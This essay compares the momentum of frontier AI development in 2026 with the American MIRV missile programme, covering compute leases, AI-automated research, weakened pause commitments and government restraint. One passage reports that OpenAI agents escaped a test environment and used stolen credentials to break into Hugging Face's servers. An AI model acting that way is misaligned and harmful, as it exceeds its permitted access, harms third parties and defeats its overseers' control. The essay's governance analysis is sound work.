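The leases most clearly limit the companies' future choices. Most had not begun by August, so they did not yet appear as debts in the companies' accounts, according to *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Oracle had promised $260 billion for leases that will start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years and last 15 to 19 years. It must pay the rent even if its customers leave, and it warned investors that the leases might not match its customer contracts.

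A lease can make a project worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Suppose a company rents a data centre for $1 billion a year. Using it for a year to train a new model would cost another $1 billion, and the model would be worth $1.5 billion. Before the company signs the lease, it should expect the whole project to lose $0.5 billion. After signing, it owes the rent anyway, so training the model leaves it $0.5 billion better off than leaving the building empty. Training the model is then a sound decision rather than an example of the sunk cost fallacy. BASF was in a similar position, because its expensive high-pressure plants made it worthwhile to look for new products.

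But training the new model would no longer be worthwhile if the company could earn $1 billion by using the data centre to run its existing models for customers. A factory that makes MIRV buses, by contrast, has few other uses. The leases therefore push companies to sell computing, and only indirectly to build more capable models. The indirect pressure may still be strong if customers leave for whichever company has the best model.

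Anthropic applied on 26 October to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange, after SpaceX's offering in June and ahead of one that investors expect from OpenAI next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic was still revising the terms on 17 November, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its cash flow for the first half of the year was $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting rule, because some notes it owed to investors had become more expensive as the company's value rose.

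Anthropic's spending commitments are a stronger reason for it to keep building than the money it has already spent, since it still has most of what it raised. It has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, roughly six times its cash, so it has to keep increasing its revenue, raise more money or renegotiate.

Selling shares could add another pressure, since outside shareholders usually want growth. But Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control for a long time through a special class of shares, which would make it difficult for them to blame the stock market if they continue to build.

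MIRV's backers never had commitments on this scale. The highest estimate for the whole programme was $20 billion, and Congress could refuse the next year's funding. Some of the data-centre leases will last six times as long as the Air Force took to develop and deploy the bus.

### Rival companies and rival countries

The Air Force and the Navy competed for missions and money, but McNamara was in charge of both and could limit the number of Minuteman missiles. Neither service would have shut down if it lost a dispute. No official has comparable authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a company that falls behind can lose its customers, its staff and eventually its independence.

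Anthropic expresses this fear strongly in its share filing. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic sees the danger, but weaker evidence of how likely it is, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list almost everything that could go wrong.

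In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave people more time to prepare, but could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. David Packard made much the same argument to Kissinger against a ban on MIRV tests, which he thought would stop the Americans but not the Soviets.

AI companies also have trouble seeing what their rivals are doing, just as neither superpower could count the warheads inside the other's missiles. Favaro and Clark think the problem is worse with AI, because training a model is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that cannot see its rival's best model has to guess how good it is, and a cautious company will guess high. This resembles the anticipatory version of action and reaction.

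Competition with China also gives companies an argument to use when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for federal AI policy, which cited the Chinese challenge in asking for relief from state laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The challenge may be real, but OpenAI had an interest in citing it, much as the Army had an interest in evidence of Soviet missile defences. Such claims are more credible when people with nothing to gain from them agree.

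Congress could impose the same limit on every American company, so that none would fall behind another by obeying it. If the domestic race is the main pressure to keep building, legislation could therefore remove much of that pressure. Congress could not impose the limit on Chinese companies, so ending a race between countries would require an international agreement. Clark does not think rivalry rules out such an agreement. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Cold War rivals "found ways to talk to each other" about a technology that threatened everyone's existence.

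### AI that helps to build AI

AI models increasingly help engineers design the next models, whereas a Minuteman III did nothing to help design its successor. Before Anthropic released a coding tool in February 2025, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Favaro and Clark. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this increase almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code.

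Writing code is only part of research. In one experiment, Anthropic had teams of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' method did not transfer well to full-size models.

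By September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falling to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies'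 models.

Readers cannot fully check this work either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn about the pace of development, and probably also increases that pace. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

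Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. Researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy more of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the two inputs:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour includes work by people and by AI, and compute means the calculation available for research. Doubling both doubles progress, while doubling only labour raises it by a factor of $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$. After allowing for the growth in compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

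Part of this disagreement is about how to classify causes. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of the acceleration that came from those computers. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to slow the process, because a government can restrict the supply of computers more easily than it can restrict a company's internal use of its own model.

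On either estimate, the feedback gives AI development a source of momentum that MIRV lacked. Each model reduces the work needed to build the next, so a company has more to lose by stopping than it did a year earlier. The process still has limits. Anthropic found that its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

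### Researchers' motives and the OpenAI dismissals

York thought that some engineers liked MIRV because it let them show off their skill. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has admitted to a similar motive. He feared how governments would use AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". *The New Yorker* reported the exchange in its 2015 article "The Doomsday Invention".

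Favaro and Clark quote Anthropic employees who sound both excited and uneasy. One calls the switch to letting Claude write code a "crazy adventure". Another feels on good days that "nothing I do matters", because the machines do everything better. The company chose these remarks and its employees have a financial interest in its success, so the remarks are only weak evidence of what most researchers want. But they suggest that people can remain enthusiastic about the technical work even when they have considerable doubts about where it leads.

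Internal dissent could slow a company down if the company tolerates it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI initially said that they had violated its procedures for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

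The researchers denied this in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of both sides. Korbak recalled hearing that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

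OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", that the three had breached trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had shared.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the information was. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do safety work. The researchers also claimed that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, but so far the main evidence for it is the researchers' letter.

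In 1969 Gerard Smith lost his argument for banning MIRV tests but kept his job. He ran a government agency whose purpose was to argue for arms control, so dissent was part of his duties. The government restricted dissent over MIRV mainly through secrecy. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety committees, which have a similar purpose to Smith's agency but belong to the organisation they are supposed to restrain.

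### Founding purposes and later ones

When OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015, it said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It presented this financial freedom as an advantage. In 2019 it said it had created a new company because it would need billions of dollars. Its stated purpose was still to benefit humanity, and the nonprofit kept control.

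Anthropic's change is closer to the history of MIRV. In March 2023 the company argued in "Core Views on AI Safety" that it needed advanced models to study their dangers. But it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because, it wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In 2022 it had kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and telling investors that its business depended on automating AI research.

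Anthropic could answer that its circumstances have changed but its purpose has not, because a company that wants to influence how others develop AI may have to keep up with them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building ever better successors. His statement is technically compatible with the plan in the share filing, since Anthropic could automate the research and still have people oversee it, but the emphasis is very different. Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

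Some of this difference is due to the audience. A share filing has to attract investors, while Kaplan was writing about how companies might limit the pace of development. McNamara also chose his reasons to suit his listeners. For AI companies, as for McNamara, purchases are better evidence than public statements. Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments indicate that it expects to need much more computing.

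The ABM Treaty removed the official reason for MIRV, so the government had to reveal whether it would continue the program without that reason. Nothing similar has happened to the AI companies, which is an important gap in the comparison. Anthropic's main reason for staying at the front is that less careful developers might otherwise get there first. That may well be true, but it gives little guidance about when to stop, because Anthropic can give the same reason in almost any circumstances as long as someone less careful is close behind.

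### Customers, algorithms and the limits of momentum

The companies also build because people want the product. MIRV had one buyer, the government that ordered it, whereas Anthropic has many customers, and its revenue has grown to exceed its spending on computing, according to Parekh. Its leaders also expect AI to do enormous good in science and medicine. If they are right, a delay would hurt patients as well as shareholders. A company's belief in its product and its ability to sell it are enough to explain why it builds, without a theory of technological momentum.

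Customer demand explains continued sales better than it explains the speed of development, though. If no company offered a better model next year, most customers would presumably go on using this year's. They demand a better one mainly because a competing AI company may offer it.

Kaplan's post also complicates any argument that data centres are driving development. He writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that outsiders had generally guessed higher. So a company with a fixed number of chips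 could still have made much of this progress, which was not an automatic result of filling larger data centres.

But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to find better methods. Some of these methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company with few chips would have little reason to develop it. Davidson doubts that this effect would slow AI's improvement of AI very much. Anthropic has not published how much each method contributed, so the relative importance of hardware and ideas remains uncertain.

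If Kaplan is right, more of the momentum lies in people, methods and models than in buildings. This fits Hughes's theory, since he counted skills and organisations as part of a technical system. Momentum of this kind is also harder to reverse. McNamara could have stopped MIRV by refusing to fund the bus, but a company that has learned a better way to train models keeps that knowledge even if it cancels its next data centre.

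Some scholars put more weight on competition than on forces inside the system. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) that technology follows a predictable path mainly where economic and military rivals punish those who depart from it. On that view, the pressure to keep building should fall sharply if rivals stop, whereas Hughes's theory implies that a company with contracts to honour and thousands of specialised staff would still find it hard to change course.

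Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022) whether the competitors have a good reason to race. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains at the loser's expense. If advanced AI might escape everyone's control, the winner could lose as much as anybody, and a selfish competitor might do better by going slowly whatever the others did. Her argument depends on how large the danger is and how much one competitor's caution reduces it. Companies that think they are safer than their rivals will tend to judge both in a way that favours continuing.

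Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it. If that is accurate, competition is the main reason the company keeps building, as Dafoe's theory would predict. But a promise is easy to make when it depends on a verification system nobody has built, and the leases will probably have begun by the time one exists.

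## 2019 to 2026: attempts at restraint in AI and how they fared

Since 2019, companies, campaigners and governments have tried to restrain AI at four stages: research into new methods, the training of a model, its release, and its use by customers. The stage matters because a company that only postpones a release can keep improving the model in private and use it to help build the next one. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so. This is one of several conditional promises AI companies have made, and Anthropic has already rewritten an earlier one.

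### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because it feared malicious uses, and would release a smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The smaller model was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. In May OpenAI began to call its plan a "staged release", and it published successively larger versions until it released the full model in November.

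OpenAI made this decision alone and gave up little by it, since GPT-2 was not a product and OpenAI's own researchers could use the full model throughout. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute also withheld the large versions of GROVER, a similar model, as OpenAI noted in a six-month review. But in August *Wired* reported that two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own version of GPT-2, using cloud computing worth about $50,000. When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It had kept to its schedule anyway, to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

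The delay did give people time to study the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is at least as consistent with critics' view that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger as with the view that caution prevented harm.

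In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as a paid online service, explaining that this would bring in money and let it cut off people who misused the model. OpenAI held GPT-3 back for much longer than GPT-2, now that doing so was also good for its business.

### The letter asking for six months

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not calling for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. According to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), more than 30,000 people signed the letter.

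None of the leading companies announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A pause might therefore have disrupted OpenAI's work little at first.

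Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that executives had carried on because they were in a "race to the bottom". An organiser would naturally prefer that explanation, since it implies that the executives privately agreed with him. But many people in the field disagreed, and a company that doubts the danger will keep training whether or not it has rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the letter's premise, and several researchers who study the present harms of AI complained that it drew attention to speculative ones.

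The 2023 letter also required more coordination than Senator Muskie's 1969 proposal for a six-month halt to MIRV tests, which the United States could have begun alone. The letter called for all the main developers to pause together, publicly and verifiably, but nobody had a way to verify a pause. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, and no government did.

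### Promises to pause under stated conditions

Companies were more willing to promise that they would pause if their models became dangerous. The best-known promise is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) first put into effect that September. It defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would need the third level, with stronger protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these requirements.

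Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not relax its standards on the grounds that other companies' models already posed a danger, since that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do so.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In its first version, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer.

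Anthropic's promise to pause survived three revisions, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The details became looser, however. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations to six months, partly because its last round had been three days late and it thought a three-month schedule led to rushed tests. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between its current models and the next danger threshold, because its tests were not good enough to measure one. In May 2025 it stopped requiring third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied the third level to a model.

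Each change had a reasonable explanation, and the policy did affect what the company built. According to Anthropic (2026), it led to better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost to the business.

Then, in February 2026, Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause. In the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now lists what the whole industry should do, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

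- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

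The list omits the case in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, or safeguards Anthropic cannot assess. This is the situation the company says it is preparing for. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a July revision, kept the appendix on competitors.

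An executive told *Time*, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the promise openly and, by its own account, before it faced a situation in which pausing alone would be unsafe. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to be in that position.

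Another reason, besides competition, was that Anthropic found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and security requirements that it could not meet without government help.

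Anthropic's new policy describes many of its safety plans as public goals instead of "hard commitments". Admiral Levering Smith made a similar change in the 1960s when he had Poseidon's accuracy requirement relabelled as a goal. But Smith wanted to avoid the work, whereas Anthropic says it wants to do the work and cannot guarantee success.

The effect is clearest for AI that does AI research. The February policy sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That sounds close to the threshold, but METR used a different baseline and attributed only part of the increase to AI. If Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, its company plan calls for ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development and an externally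 reviewed report on the risks, but does not require a pause.

### What Moonshot took out of its model

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, chose a narrower kind of restraint. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and modify them. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

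Moonshot measured the effect by asking the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. A version trained on all the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the released version and 33.3% for the previous model, K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released version therefore kept about five-sixths of the fully trained version's improvement over K3.

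An attacker could probably recover the rest by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time in three attempts would have a chance $p$ of about 0.43 on each one, since

$$1 - (1 - p)^3 = 0.81$$

The chance of at least one success would then be 89% in four attempts and 94% in five. Real tasks vary, and the model may fail some of them however often it tries, so this calculation probably exaggerates how easily an attacker could close the gap.

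The restraint does not seem to have hurt Moonshot much elsewhere. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. The weights became public on 4 November, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026).

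Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the removal moved K3.1 Pro from just above that model to just below it. But this limit rises whenever another developer advances. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) summarises results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Under Moonshot's rule, a capability too dangerous to release this spring may be acceptable by autumn, which is reasoning Anthropic had rejected in its 2023 footnote.

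Moonshot also had reason to expect trouble from governments. In July, British and American testers had examined K3's hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. China proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware about a week before the launch, which was probably too late to explain a change in training.

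### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (*Lawfare*, October 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

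Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its best models. The Commerce Department's order shows that a government can still control an AI company that has contracts and customers. McNamara could have refused to pay for the MIRV bus. The department had no such budget to cut, but its legal order took effect at least as fast as a refusal to pay would have.

The order restrained release and use, however, and there is no sign that it slowed development. Anthropic released successors to both models in November. In a June executive order, the government had also asked companies for access to top models up to 30 days before release, while stating that it was not requiring licenses. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *Lawfare* concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. A licensing system could restrain AI considerably, but so far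 the government has used its power to check models that companies had already built.

### Slowing down together

During 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported all this in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026).

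American antitrust law generally lets a company reduce its own output but forbids competitors from agreeing to reduce theirs together. The subscribers would therefore have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Evidence of a slowdown would also help them, but METR found that Anthropic was accelerating that autumn.

The suit still exposes a difficulty. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because competitors might not pause, and antitrust law makes it risky to arrange a pause with them. A waiver is one solution, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators ("AI & Antitrust", November 2026). Congress could also require every company to slow down, so that they would not need an agreement.

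Antitrust law is a less convincing excuse for doing nothing. Companies can take many steps that don't involve reducing output together, such as publishing safety test results. Judging by his remark, Altman, at least, did not think the law prevented useful work. MIRV's opponents had no equivalent problem, because the competitors were two governments, which can sign a treaty.

### The cryptography dispute

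In December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The companies' AI models had found such weaknesses, and the companies had told the government. The NSA asked both to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Digg summarised the story in "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports" (December 2026).

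On 5 December the companies published a "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography". They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause, so they restricted publication and use while continuing the research.

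The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defended something close to this position in "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less" (December 2026). Goldwasser wanted careful disclosure but no slowdown, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the repairs. The NSA has an interest in keeping some weaknesses secret and unrepaired because it also breaks codes, though it may know of dangers that outsiders do not.

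Physicists had a similar argument in 1939, which Katja Grace described in a 2015 study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*. Szilárd feared a German atomic bomb and asked other physicists not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American journals and scientists adopted voluntary secrecy in 1940, after the war had begun and more scientists were convinced of the danger. But Szilárd never asked his own side to stop the research, only to stop publishing it.

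### What decided each outcome

| Attempt | Stage | Who decided | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release | OpenAI | Its own schedule; others were also catching up |
| Open letter, 2023 | Training | Each company | Competition and disagreement about the risk |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | Training and release | Anthropic | Expected competition, and thresholds that were hard to apply |
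| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Training data | Moonshot | A low cost, and a standard tied to rivals |
| Export-control order, 2026 | Release and use | Commerce Department | Law |
| Joint slowdown, 2026 | Training | No one yet | Competition and antitrust law |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Research | The companies, so far | Disagreement about the risk |

The successful attempts delayed a release, narrowed it, or removed one skill from a model. None clearly stopped a leading company from training a more capable model.

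Technological momentum is hard to find as a separate cause. No company said that its leases or staff forced it to continue. This is weak evidence, because a company would rather blame its competitors, and large spending commitments make falling behind more painful. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already citing competitors when they had far fewer commitments than now. The order of June 2026 suggests that a government could overcome the pressure at the point of release if it were determined enough.

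### Nuclear precedents for restraint

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, drew three lessons from nuclear history in "How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?" (2019). Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Organised groups of experts can persuade governments to accept arms control. Complicated military systems will have accidents even when people are nominally in charge of them.

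The norm against spreading nuclear weapons has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, three months before the first Minuteman III missiles entered service. It kept most countries from getting a first bomb but did not stop the two leading powers from putting more warheads on their missiles. Frontier AI companies are more like those two powers than like a country without a nuclear programme, so MIRV is the closer precedent, though a less encouraging one.

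The lesson about experts has a similar limit. Scientists who understood missile defence helped both governments reach the ABM Treaty, but many of the same people failed to stop MIRV. Their arguments against MIRV were no worse, but Nixon wanted MIRVs more than he wanted a large missile defence.

Maas later argued in "Paths Untaken" (2022) that people underestimate how often societies hold back a technology. Weapons that governments decline to build leave much less for historians to study. His point applies to MIRV, which attracts historians because the United States built it. They have written far less about the re-entry vehicle that Avco designed in 1962 to dodge interceptors.

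Grace made a broader case in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI", listing valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification of people and some kinds of geoengineering. These are counterexamples to the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. It is less clear how far they apply to AI, because human cloning had no trillion-dollar industry behind it and many people found it repugnant, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

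### Money, customers and something to trade

Governments paid for nearly all MIRV development, so a few officials and members of Congress could have ended it by withholding money. AI companies can raise money from investors and customers in many countries, so the government lacks one of its best tools for restraining them. It can still use licences, export controls and the supply of chips.

AI is harder to restrain than MIRVs were because it has civilian uses, and a delay would obviously hurt some people, such as patients who need a new treatment. But civilian uses also helped nuclear restraint. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries with MIRVs had no comparable civilian benefit to offer. An exchange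 like the treaty's could work for AI if the leading developers offered useful models or computing to countries and companies that accepted limits.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued that nuclear nonproliferation is a poor model for AI because the knowledge needed to build capable systems is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They expected that trying to confine AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave society badly prepared when the controls failed. They preferred to strengthen defences against misuse.

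The reproduction of GPT-2 by two graduates in about six months supports their argument, as does the shrinking gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. The argument is weaker against a pause at the frontier, which would need to bind only the few companies able to train the best models. But a long pause would become harder to maintain as more companies caught up.

### No flight test to watch

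MIRV's opponents could focus on flight tests, which radar could detect, but AI has no single equivalent. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers also test their models constantly, in private.

Regulators have tried to use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models to cover. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report runs above $10^{26}$ operations. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that figure, so a rule based on it would not have covered them.

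AI also has no single moment like MIRV's point of no return, after which a rival has to assume that the weapon is in service. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still could not tell whether some had crossed its biology threshold. A foreign government would know much less. Publishing a model's weights comes closest, because everyone can see it happen and the developer cannot take the files back. But a company that never publishes its weights can use a model internally to speed up its research without outsiders seeing any comparable event.

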